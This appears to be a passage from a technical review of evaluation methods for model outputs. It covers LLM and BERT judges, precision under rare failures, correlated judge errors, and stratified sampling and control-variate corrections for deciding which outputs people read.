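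Playbooks are harder to label this way. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained and tested the model only on answers that are objectively right or wrong, and they leave open-ended text to future work. A playbook may contain 20 sound steps and one dangerous one, and a single probability would not identify the dangerous step. Security experts would also have to label many playbooks for training, or at least check a larger model's labels. And because the model, like BLEU, relies on the reference being correct, an outdated advisory would make the results of both misleading.

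Even with short answers, many flagged ones can be correct when failures are rare. On questions about passages, BERT-as-a-Judge's labels differed from Nemotron's 10.8% of the time on average. If it made mistakes at that rate on both right and wrong answers, then among 1,000 answers with 100 failures, it would flag about 89 failures and 97 correct answers. Someone would still have to read all 186 to remove the false alarms and find out what went wrong in the rest.

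## News summaries: finding the rare bad output with language-model judges

BERT-as-a-Judge works on short answers that are either right or wrong. For longer text, the main alternative to a similarity score is a general-purpose LLM judge that follows written criteria. Meng and colleagues chose not to use LLM judges to detect failures in their threat-intelligence study. Research on news summaries measures how many of the poor outputs judges find, so we can use it to test that decision.

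### Poor summaries in SummEval

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 examples based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries come from 23 older systems, seven of which only select sentences from the article. Three developers of summarization systems and four crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (organization), consistency (no claims that the article doesn't support), fluency (grammar and formatting) and relevance (only important information).

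The researchers treated the developers' ratings as correct and counted a summary as poor on a given quality if its average rating was 3 or lower. They had language models from 2023 and 2024 analyze and rate each summary. The models saw the article and the rating criteria, but not the reference summary. The table shows how well GPT-4 and the crowdworkers identified the poor summaries.

| Quality | Share poor | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Crowd precision | Crowd recall |
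|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 65% | 71% | 8% | 17% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% | 9% | 30% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 44% | 69% | 24% | 17% |

The crowdworkers did little better than chance at identifying poor summaries. Flagging summaries at random would give a precision equal to the share of poor ones, and the crowdworkers' precision was never far above that. For consistency, it was slightly below. GPT-4 did much better but still missed more than half of the summaries with poor coherence or fluency.

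GPT-4 often failed to detect text copied from the article. One summary mentions twice that the footballer Andros Townsend came on late in a goalless draw. The developers gave it 2, 1 and 2 for coherence, while GPT-4 gave it 4 and praised its logical flow.

Other disagreements were about the criteria. One summary said that Real Madrid beat Chile, a national team. The developers all gave it 5 for fluency, which doesn't cover factual accuracy, but GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude each gave it 1, partly because of the false statements. A security team might not mind the judges confusing fluency with accuracy, since it would want to catch false statements under any criterion. The developers also made mistakes, such as rating one summary 4, 4 and 5 for fluency even though it says "Porto beat 5-0" about a match that Porto lost. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms are therefore probably correct.

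Li and colleagues found that judges miss many poor outputs, but they did not test BLEU or ROUGE on the same summaries, so their results don't show that a similarity score would miss fewer.

### Why high agreement can hide missed failures

GPT-4 agreed with the developers about fluency 93% of the time, but a judge that passed every summary would agree 92.9% of the time and find none of the poor ones. Of every 1,000 summaries, only 71 had poor fluency. GPT-4 flagged 59 summaries, 31 of them correctly, so it missed 40 poor ones and raised 28 false alarms. That makes 68 mistakes, compared with 71 for the judge that passed everything.

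Because most of the summaries are acceptable, agreement mostly reflects performance on those. Precision and recall for the poor summaries better measure how well a judge finds failures.

Recall can also mislead if a judge flags many outputs regardless of quality. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted faults in records of AI agent runs. Four types of fault left the judge's input unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, because it flagged the same runs without them. Comparing the judge's verdict on each faulty output with its verdict on a sound version exposes this problem.

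### Rare failures in a deployed product

When failures are rare, a judge's precision falls, just as a similarity cutoff's does. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students, had this problem with judges that check for faults such as unsafe advice, false claims and cut-off responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of those failures.

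The company chose a judge model separately for each kind of fault, rewrote the criteria so that only clear and serious faults counted, and ran some judges up to five times, flagging an output only if it failed every run. On a test set of 2,482 cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 (one case can get several flags), while confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%.

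Requiring a unanimous verdict makes subtle failures easier to miss. Suppose that a judge flags an acceptable output 30% of the time and a subtle failure 80% of the time, and that its runs are independent. If all five runs had to agree, the judge would flag the acceptable output only 0.2% of the time, but it would catch the subtle failure only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues checked that the new judges still caught all 570 failures in a separate set, but those failures were synthetic and deliberately obvious, so the result is weak evidence about subtle ones.

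The judges were also unstable. When a vendor upgraded the model that checked factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before concluding that the product had not changed. BLEU gives the same score every time if its settings stay fixed.

### Judges with newer models

Judges have improved since GPT-4. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 checked 3,000 answers against supplied evidence; half were correct and half contained hallucinations. It caught 79.6% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 97.1% of the correct ones. If only 1% of answers were wrong, GPT-6 would, at the same rates, flag about 8 wrong answers and 29 correct ones per 1,000.

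Errors in the test labels probably make GPT-6 look worse than it is. In a subset of 240 answers, people rechecked the ones that GPT-6 or JEV, a much cheaper judge, had apparently got wrong. After they corrected the labels, GPT-6's mistakes fell from 32 to 4. The corrected count may be slightly too low, because they rechecked few of the answers on which both judges matched the label.

The results for longer text were much worse. GPT-5.4 agreed with 69.3% of the labels on 400 document summaries. On 200 general responses, which it judged without a reference, it agreed with 56%, when guessing would give about 50%, and its average stated confidence was 0.96. The labels for these longer texts may contain errors, and GPT-6 might have done better, but the researchers did not test it on them. A judge with no source to check the text against will still return a verdict, but that verdict may be little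 better than guessing, even when its stated confidence is high. A judge of response plans should therefore at least see the current advisory.

### Panels and shared errors

A panel of judges could correct individual judges' mistakes if its members made different ones. Li and colleagues tested two panels, averaging the ratings within each. One had three strong judges (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet) and the other had three weaker ones (GPT-3.5, Mistral 8x7B and Prometheus 2). The table compares each panel's F1 for finding poor summaries with that of its best member.

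| Quality | Best strong judge | Strong panel | Best weak judge | Weak panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong panel gained only 0.02 or 0.03 over its best member, and the weak panel gained almost nothing. A panel is more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which judge is best. In judging consistency, the median single judge had an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the median panel of three.

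Shared errors help explain why the gains are so small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli measured how strongly their errors were correlated and took the average, $\bar\phi$. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is then

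$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if they were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so judges may share fewer errors on clearer tasks.

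*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations for labeling shopping data together beat every individual judge, although it estimates that they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a second judge should come from a different developer.

### Describing errors instead of scoring them

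A fixed set of scores can also fail to capture faults that a judge detects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand whose judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation. It recorded 113 of these as brand-voice problems, the nearest category available. The system's final pass-or-fail check did not use the scores, so none of the conversations failed. The "one in five" in the title is the share of problems that the final check caught. The judge itself detected many more.

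In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) had a model describe errors in free text instead of choosing from fixed categories. They started with outputs that had scored poorly on another metric. For each one, the model received the task, the reference and the output, and described the most important problem.

The model then groups these descriptions one at a time. Suppose the first describes a response plan that names a patch for the wrong Exchange version. The model creates an error type, gives it a short name and description, and sets its count to 1. If the next description concerns another wrong version, the model assigns it to the same type and raises the count to 2. If the third describes a plan that never disconnects the infected server, the model creates a second type. The final report lists the types and their counts. Because the model never revises earlier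 assignments, the order of the outputs can affect the groups.

Giving a model all the descriptions at once is simpler, but it worked only for small sets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct groups and 0 is chance, GPT-4o's score on artificial data fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of descriptions grew from 100 to 1,000. Grouping descriptions one at a time scored much better, averaging 0.73 across the artificial sets.

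To test the method on real errors, the researchers wrote their own descriptions of 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared these with GPT-4o's descriptions and judged that they identified the same problem in 66% of cases. An earlier version of the paper (2025) breaks this figure down by dataset. GPT-4o matched the human description in 94% of cases for pizza orders converted into structured data, but in only 19% for everyday questions with longer answers. Response plans probably have more in common with the long answers. Some mismatches were harmless, as when a person wrote that an answer had hit the length limit and GPT-4o called it incomplete. But the annotators skipped outputs with several problems or apparently wrong references, which would have been harder for GPT-4o.

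The groups were less reliable than the descriptions. On the real data, GPT-4o's agreement with the human-made groups averaged only 0.14. In a task about rewriting offensive sentences, GPT-4o counted two refusals and the human annotator counted six. A report like this can help people decide what kinds of error to look for, but they should check the counts before relying on them.

The method was still useful to developers. In a case study, the researchers revised three simple systems twice, using only the generated reports.

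| Task | Initial score | After first revision | After second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 4% | 30% | 62% |
| Sorting words | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Recommending movies | 78% | 80% | 80% |

Some of the largest gains came from simple fixes. The first report on the date task showed that the scoring program had marked 29 right answers wrong because the model wrote "(A) 10/15/1924" where the program expected only "(A)". On the sorting task, responses were incomplete, so the researchers raised the length limit. Reading a handful of outputs would probably have revealed both problems, but developers often skip that step.

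The qualitative judge can't replace the initial detector. When Chirkova and colleagues let models review all outputs and report "no issue", the models tended to invent problems in correct ones. Wrong explanations can also make a verdict hard to audit. In one case, GPT-4o blamed a failure on extra words in the answer, even though the program passed any answer that contained the reference text, so extra words could not have caused the failure.

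### Fitting metrics and judges to human ratings

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of detector in *AutoMetrics*. Their system has a library of 48 existing metrics and also generates new LLM judges for the task at hand, typically 17 of them. It selects the 30 most relevant metrics and judges, runs them on outputs that people have rated, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that best tracks the ratings. Let *X* hold the standardized scores, with one row per output and one column per metric, and let *y* hold the ratings. The weights are

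$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \text{cov}(Xw, y)^2 = \frac{X^\top y}{\|X^\top y\|}$$

Each metric's weight is therefore proportional to its correlation with the human ratings. This keeps the weights fairly stable when two metrics are nearly identical, whereas ordinary regression might give them large weights with opposite signs. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits them again.

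About 80 ratings were enough for most of the benefit. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, AutoMetrics agreed with human rankings better than a single judge did on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For simplified sentences, tau rose from 0.294 to 0.316. If we ignore ties, 0.316 means the system put about 66% of pairs in the same order as people did. For product descriptions, tau rose more, from 0.272 to 0.382. With GPT-4o mini, the method failed on travel plans, where tau was −0.034.

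Ryan and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked all outputs, not how many bad ones they found. If 7% of outputs are bad, as with fluency in SummEval, a random sample of 80 outputs will include only about five or six failures. The weights fitted to those ratings would then mostly reflect differences among acceptable outputs. A team that wants to find failures should include more suspected failures among the outputs it rates. It would also have to refit the weights after changing the judge model, because metrics generated with one model worked less well with another.

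### Sending disagreements to people

A judge and a similarity score make different errors, so a team could run both and have people read the outputs on which they disagree. BLEU gives a score of zero to "install the update then reboot exchange", a sound paraphrase that a judge can accept. A judge, unlike BLEU, may report a nonexistent problem in a plan that closely follows the advisory. In a score-binned procedure, the disagreements would be plans in the top bins that the judge marks as failures and plans in the bottom bins that it passes.

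In the question-answering example, a similarity cutoff applied to 1,000 answers flagged 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones. Suppose a judge catches 70% of failures and flags 5% of acceptable outputs, about as well as GPT-4 did on consistency in SummEval. If the cutoff and the judge make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| | Failed | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
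| Both flag it | 56 | 9 |
| Only the score flags it | 24 | 171 |
| Only the judge flags it | 14 | 36 |
| Neither flags it | 6 | 684 |

The team would find 38 failures by reading the 245 outputs on which the two methods disagree. If it also counts every output flagged by both methods as a failure, it identifies 94 of the 100 failures, with nine false alarms. Reading all 260 outputs flagged by the score would take slightly longer and find only 80 failures.

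*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method. Two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared 1,730 corrections by a version of GPT-4o with the references they differed from to decide which was better. The judges agreed on 64% of them, and people decided the rest. Overall, 74% of the corrections were judged at least as good as the reference, so a difference from the reference usually wasn't an error.

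When the two judges disagreed, people preferred the reference in about 18% of cases and rated the two versions equally good in roughly 69%. When the judges agreed, people preferred the reference in 31% of cases. The judges mostly disagreed when the two versions were close in quality, so their disagreement was a poor way to find failures. Disagreement between a judge and a similarity score may work better because the two methods differ more, but Labib and colleagues did not test that.

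The independence assumption is optimistic, especially if both methods rely on the same outdated advisory, so the judge should see the vendor's current version rather than the saved reference. People should also read a random sample of the outputs that neither method flags. In the example, a sample of 100 from those 690 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the six missed failures, so it could reveal a large shared blind spot but not a small one.

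## Human evaluation of translation: using score bins to choose what people read

Experts need a long time to mark every error in a translation, so evaluators often pay for ratings of only part of a test set. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, used metric scores to help choose that part. They used the scores only for this selection and left unread translations unlabelled, whereas the threat-intelligence procedure labels unread items by score.

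The goal was to predict the average rating that one rater would have given the whole test set. The same method works for a failure rate, which is the average of ones (failures) and zeros (passes).

### The stratified estimate

The simplest approach is to read *n* outputs at random and average the verdicts. By bad luck, however, the sample may contain too many outputs from one difficult document. Stratified sampling limits this kind of luck by dividing the outputs into bins and drawing a random sample from each. If bin *l* holds $N_l$ of the *N* outputs, and the outputs that people read from it have an average rating of $\hat\mu_l$, the estimate for the whole set is

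$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_l \frac{N_l}{N}\, \hat{\mu}_l$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would equal the true value. A random sample from a bin gives an unbiased estimate of that bin's average, and the evaluator knows the bin sizes exactly, so the weighted sum is also unbiased. This holds even if the score is useless, as long as people read at least one randomly chosen output from every bin.

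The quality of the score does affect how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the truth. Let $\sigma_l$ be the standard deviation of the ratings within bin *l* and $n_l$ the number of outputs read from it. When people read a small share of each bin, the variance, as Zuev (2013) gives it in *Stratified Random Sampling*, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \approx \sum_l \left(\frac{N_l}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_l^2}{n_l}$$

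The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives a typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Only variation within bins contributes to it, because each bin has a fixed weight.

The evaluator still has to divide the *n* readings among the bins. Proportional allocation gives each bin a share that matches its size. Optimal allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes the variation within each bin into account:

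$$\text{proportional: } n_l = n\,\frac{N_l}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } n_l = n\,\frac{N_l\,\sigma_l}{\sum_j N_j\,\sigma_j}$$

Quantile bins all contain the same number of outputs, so proportional allocation means reading the same number from each bin. The stratified estimate is then the plain average of all the verdicts.

### Three bins and 100 readings

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, 200 of which are failures. A metric sorts all the outputs into three bins of different sizes, and people have time to read 100 outputs. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail verdict in a bin with failure rate *p* is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

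| Bin | Outputs | Failure rate | Failures | Standard deviation | Proportional readings | Optimal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 200 | 60% | 120 | 0.49 | 20 | 31 |
| Middle scores | 300 | 20% | 60 | 0.40 | 30 | 38 |
| High scores | 500 | 4% | 20 | 0.20 | 50 | 31 |

A plain random sample has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \cdot 0.8/100}$, or 4.0 percentage points. For the stratified designs, the formula above gives

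$$\text{proportional: } \sqrt{\frac{0.2\cdot 0.24 + 0.3\cdot 0.16 + 0.5\cdot 0.0384}{100}} = 0.034$$

$$\text{optimal: } \frac{0.2\cdot 0.49 + 0.3\cdot 0.40 + 0.5\cdot 0.196}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.032$$

or 3.4 and 3.2 points. (All three errors would be about 5% smaller if we allowed for the fact that 100 readings are a tenth of the whole set.) A random sample would need about 139 readings to match the proportional design and 160 to match the optimal one.

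This saving is useful, but the estimate is still rough. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so even with proportional allocation, a team that estimated a 20% failure rate could say only that the true rate was probably between 13% and 27%.

Under optimal allocation, low-scoring outputs make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole set, so readers would find 27 failures on average. Reporting 27% as the failure rate would overstate it. The team has to weight each bin's failure rate by the bin's share of the whole set, which brings the estimate back to 20%.

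A more serious difficulty is that optimal allocation depends on the standard deviations, which nobody knows before reading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes one solution, a pilot in which people read ten outputs from each bin. The results are used to estimate the standard deviations and then allocate the remaining readings. In the example, ten readings from the high-scoring bin would contain no failures about two thirds of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the largest bin would get no more readings. To prevent this, the design adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot result. Ten passes out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21, close to the true 0.20.

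### When the bins hardly differ

The advantage of proportional allocation over a plain random sample has a simple form. In *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation* (2013), Zuev shows that the variance falls by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_l \frac{N_l}{N}\,(\mu_l - \mu)^2$$

where $\mu_l$ is the true average in bin *l* and $\mu$ the average over the whole set. The gain depends entirely on how far apart the bins' averages are. In the example it comes to 28% of the random sample's variance.

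Now suppose the metric is weaker and the three failure rates are 25%, 20% and 18%. The overall rate is still 20%, and low-scoring outputs fail more often. But stratifying only lowers the standard error from 4.00 points to 3.99, which reduces the reading needed for the same precision by less than 1%. The formula uses the squared differences between failure rates, so a somewhat informative score can barely help stratification. BLEU was about this weak on Galen's drug book, where stratifying by the five BLEU bins would reduce the variance by only about 2%.

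A useless score does little harm under proportional allocation. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* by shuffling the scores among the outputs, which removed any connection with quality, and forming the bins again. The average squared error was between 0.9991 and 1.0014 times the error without score bins.

### Results for translation

Saldías and colleagues tested stratification on data that people had already rated in full, so they could check estimates from a sample against the full ratings. The data were English–German and Chinese–English news translations from WMT's 2020 competition. Raters used MQM, which gave each segment (usually a sentence) a score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Each test used one rater's scores for one translation system, about 710 segments for German and 1,000 for Chinese. The researchers drew 100 samples at each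 size, from 5% to 50% of the segments.

They binned the segments either by document, since segments from the same document tend to be of similar quality, or by metric score. For the metric bins, they averaged ten metrics, sorted the segments by the result, and cut the list into bins of about 80. The table shows the average distance between the estimate and the true average, over all sample sizes.

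| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Document bins, proportional allocation | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Score bins, proportional allocation | 0.157 | 0.246 |
| Document bins, attempted optimal allocation | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| Random sample, corrected with metric scores | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Document bins, proportional allocation, corrected with metric scores | 0.147 | 0.224 |

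Proportional score bins reduced the error by 8% for German and 15% for Chinese. Document bins did almost as well without any metric, but they are small, with about 11 segments each for German. A 5% sample of the 710 German segments is about 36 readings for some 65 documents, so many documents went unread and the estimate was no longer strictly unbiased.

The metrics' scores correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.28 to 0.41 for German and 0.43 to 0.47 for Chinese. For Chinese, translation length correlated with the ratings at 0.44, higher than COMET did. Evaluators without a good metric could therefore try binning by length, although length might be less informative for other tasks.

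The attempt at optimal allocation made the estimates about 25% worse than random sampling for German and 23% worse for Chinese. The researchers did not know how much the ratings varied within each bin, so they used the variation in metric scores instead. They also tried two versions that updated the allocation after each new rating. One did somewhat better than the original attempt and the other did worse, but neither matched random sampling. The researchers left the reason open, but Liu and colleagues' later results help explain it.

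These gains are averages, and a single sample can still give a poor estimate. With document bins, the error for German averaged 0.158, with a standard deviation of 0.118 across samples. Saldías and colleagues wanted to let raters stop once the estimate was accurate enough, but they could not find a useful guarantee of accuracy. Even with information available only from the complete ratings, a 95% guarantee from a 10% sample allowed an error of 0.61 for German. That is larger than the differences among six of the seven machine translation systems, whose average scores were within 0.46 of one another. The researchers therefore recommend the method for getting a better estimate from a fixed number of readings, not for deciding when to stop.

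The choice of rater also mattered more than the sampling method. When the researchers predicted one rater's average from two other raters' complete ratings, they were off by about 0.3 for German and 0.8 for Chinese. A random sample of less than 10% of the rater's own scores gave a closer prediction. If a security team's readers disagree this much about what counts as a failure, agreeing on the criteria will probably improve the estimate more than better bins.

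### Correcting the estimate with scores

The last two rows of the table use the scores a second time, after the reading. Every output has a metric score, including those that nobody read, so the evaluator can check whether the sample's scores are typical. If the sample has an average rating of $\bar{y}$ and an average score of $\bar{s}$, and the average score of the whole set is $\bar{S}$, the corrected estimate is

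$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} + b\,(\bar{S} - \bar{s})$$

where *b* is the change in rating that usually goes with a one-point change in score.

Suppose 23 of 100 randomly chosen outputs are failures. The 100 outputs have an average BLEU score of 0.30, while the whole set averages 0.32. Suppose also that the failure rate falls by one percentage point for each 0.01 increase in BLEU, so *b* is −1. The sample has too many low-scoring outputs, so it probably overstates the failure rate. The corrected estimate is 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21, or 21%.

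This correction, which statisticians call a control variate, leaves the estimate unbiased for any *b* fixed in advance, even if the metric is badly biased. Estimating *b* from the same readings can introduce a small bias, but Saldías and colleagues saw no noticeable harm with samples as small as 30.

With the best *b*, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and ratings. In an extended version, BLEURT, a trained metric, had correlations of 0.41 for German and 0.46 for Chinese. By this formula, it should have reduced the standard error by 9% and 11%, which is close to the measured reductions of 8% and 10%.

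*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), which introduced control variates to language evaluation, found similarly modest gains. On news summaries, combining 100 human judgments with a metric gave an estimate as precise as 103 to 116 human judgments alone.

Corrections are also useful for comparing two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested them on six sets of WMT translations, with 20 to 200 human-rated inputs and 800 that had only metric scores. The share of human ratings a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between the two systems' differences in metric score and their differences in human score. If the single-output correlations from WMT's 2026 results held for every pair of systems, spBLEU would save about 32% and the Gemini judge about 54%.

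Gao and colleagues also computed intervals only from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge. These intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Adding more machine scores reduces random error but not the judge's bias. The corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

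### Sampling gains and estimation gains

Score bins and score corrections each helped in the translation study, but using both was hardly better than using either alone. With score bins, the correction reduced the German error only from 0.157 to 0.156. The correction helped more with document bins, because documents and scores carry different information.

Liu and colleagues studied this overlap using four datasets. In three of them, people had chosen between two model responses (648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3). In the fourth, AttributedQA, people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, with 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems. The researchers scored the preference data with two language models and used an existing automatic score for AttributedQA. They then hid the human verdicts, revealed the quarter that each method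 selected, and compared the resulting estimates with the full results.

The baseline used ten score bins with proportional allocation and no correction. Without the bins, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the AttributedQA systems.

The correction added little once the bins had grouped outputs with similar scores, because the remaining score differences within each bin are a poor guide to quality. Even the best possible linear correction, which the researchers calculated from the hidden verdicts, would have reduced the squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the correction from a few verdicts in each bin. On the preference data, fitting a separate correction in every bin raised the squared error by 3% to 9%, whereas the same kind of correction without score bins had lowered it by 5%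 to 38%.

Changing the allocation had much larger effects. The researchers estimated the variation in each bin from the automatic scores, assuming that people would nearly all reach the same verdict when a score was near 0 or 1. The resulting allocation lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The largest reduction came from a system whose five lowest-scoring bins had no variation in the human verdicts. Each of those bins needed only a couple of readings, so the rest could go to bins where verdicts varied. The largest increase came from a system whose top bin had scores close to 1, although people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin. The allocation cut it from 25 readings to 5, even though it was one of the bins that needed them. Optimal allocation may have failed in the translation study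 for a similar reason, since the metrics there poorly predicted how much the ratings varied.

This is a particular danger with BLEU. A plan that copies an advisory but gets one detail wrong can score high, so few people would read it if readers were assigned mainly to low-scoring plans. Proportional allocation avoids this problem.

Using a pilot to help decide how many outputs people read from each bin gave mixed results. Averaging the pilot-based allocation with the score-based one gave lower squared error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it helped in only one of eight tests on preference data. On AttributedQA, the nominal 95% intervals from the averaged allocation contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. One reason is that the pilot verdicts affected how many more outputs people read from each bin, and therefore how much weight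 those same verdicts had in the bin's average.

Better estimates for individual systems did not always help to choose the best one. With 250 readings per system, score-based allocation had lower squared error than proportional allocation for most systems, but it picked the true winner 97.21% of the time, compared with 99.07% for proportional allocation.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score bins, proportional allocation and no correction. Fewer bins may be better when there are few readings. In one test with 100 readings, using ten bins in each of four task groups made 40 bins, and 30 of them got only two readings. Five bins per group worked better. The 5% bins in the threat-intelligence study would spread 100 readings over 20 bins, with five in each. That is enough to estimate an overall rate, but not to estimate the rate in any one bin reliably.

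### How many human reviews to add to an LLM judge

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many outputs people need to read to reach the accuracy an evaluator wants. An LLM judge first rates all *N* outputs, and then people rate a random sample of *n*. The estimate corrects the judge's ratings using the differences between the human and judge ratings in that sample.

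Let $n^*$ be the number of human ratings that would give the desired accuracy without a judge, and $R^2$ the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. The two designs are equally accurate when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma^2\,(1-R^2)$$

The first term on the right is the variance that would remain if people rated all *N* outputs. The second is the penalty for the outputs they did not rate. Solving for *n* gives

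$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - R^2}}$$

Suppose a study needs the accuracy of 200 human ratings and $R^2$ is 0.70. People need to review 65 outputs if the judge rates 2,000, and 93 if it rates 400. However many outputs the judge rates, people need to review at least $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

An $R^2$ of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, much higher than the metrics in the 2022 translation study achieved. A correlation of 0.41 gives an $R^2$ of 0.17, so people would have to review 169 outputs instead of 65. In the three-bin example, the bins explain 28% of the variance in the verdicts, so by Kim's formula, 74 readings would match 100 from a plain random sample.

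People can also review more outputs of the kinds that the judge rates less accurately. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where $R^2$ is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching 200 human ratings takes at least 94 reviews, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, compared with about 101 if people review the same share of both groups. The saving from uneven division reached 12.9% when the groups differed greatly and was barely 2% when they differed moderately.

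These numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment, and their accuracy depends on the value of $R^2$, which an evaluator has to estimate from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, 65 reviews with 2,000 judge ratings are equivalent to about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also assumes that the human ratings are correct, which is doubtful because translation raters disagree with each other.

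### Estimating a failure rate or collecting failures

The reading described so far is meant to measure how often a model fails. A team that wants to fix the model may care more about finding as many failures as possible. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), a study of autonomous systems, treats finding failures as a separate goal from measuring average performance. Its method of selecting tests to find failures found up to twice as many as the strongest alternative with the same number of tests.

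In the three-bin example, the best way to find failures is to use all 100 readings on the lowest bin. The table compares this with the other designs.

| Readings from low, middle and high bins | Failures found on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the whole set | 20 | 4.0 points |
| 20, 30, 50 (proportional) | 20 | 3.4 points |
| 31, 38, 31 (optimal) | 27 | 3.2 points |
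| 60, 20, 20 | 41 | 3.7 points |
| 100, 0, 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |

Reading only the lowest bin finds about 60 failures, three times as many as a random sample, but misses the 80 in the other two bins. The team would learn that about 120 of the 200 lowest-scoring outputs had failed, but nothing about the other 800. As far as the team could tell, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those 800 had failed, to 92%, if all of them had.

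Failures in the translations that nobody read may also be of a different kind, so fixing only the failures found in the lowest bin might not fix them.

The fourth design in the table is a compromise that finds twice as many failures as a random sample and still estimates the failure rate slightly better, because the weights correct for the extra readings in the lowest bin. The people choosing the outputs have to pick them at random within each bin and record how many are read from each. If they pick interesting cases instead, the estimate is biased.

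The two purposes also need different measures of success. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts by how likely they are to reveal failures that a first round of testing missed. It reports the share of hidden failures found and the lift, which is the failure rate among the selected prompts divided by the rate among all the candidates. Neither measures how often the model fails overall. In the three-bin example, reading only the lowest bin finds 30% of all failures with a lift of 3.

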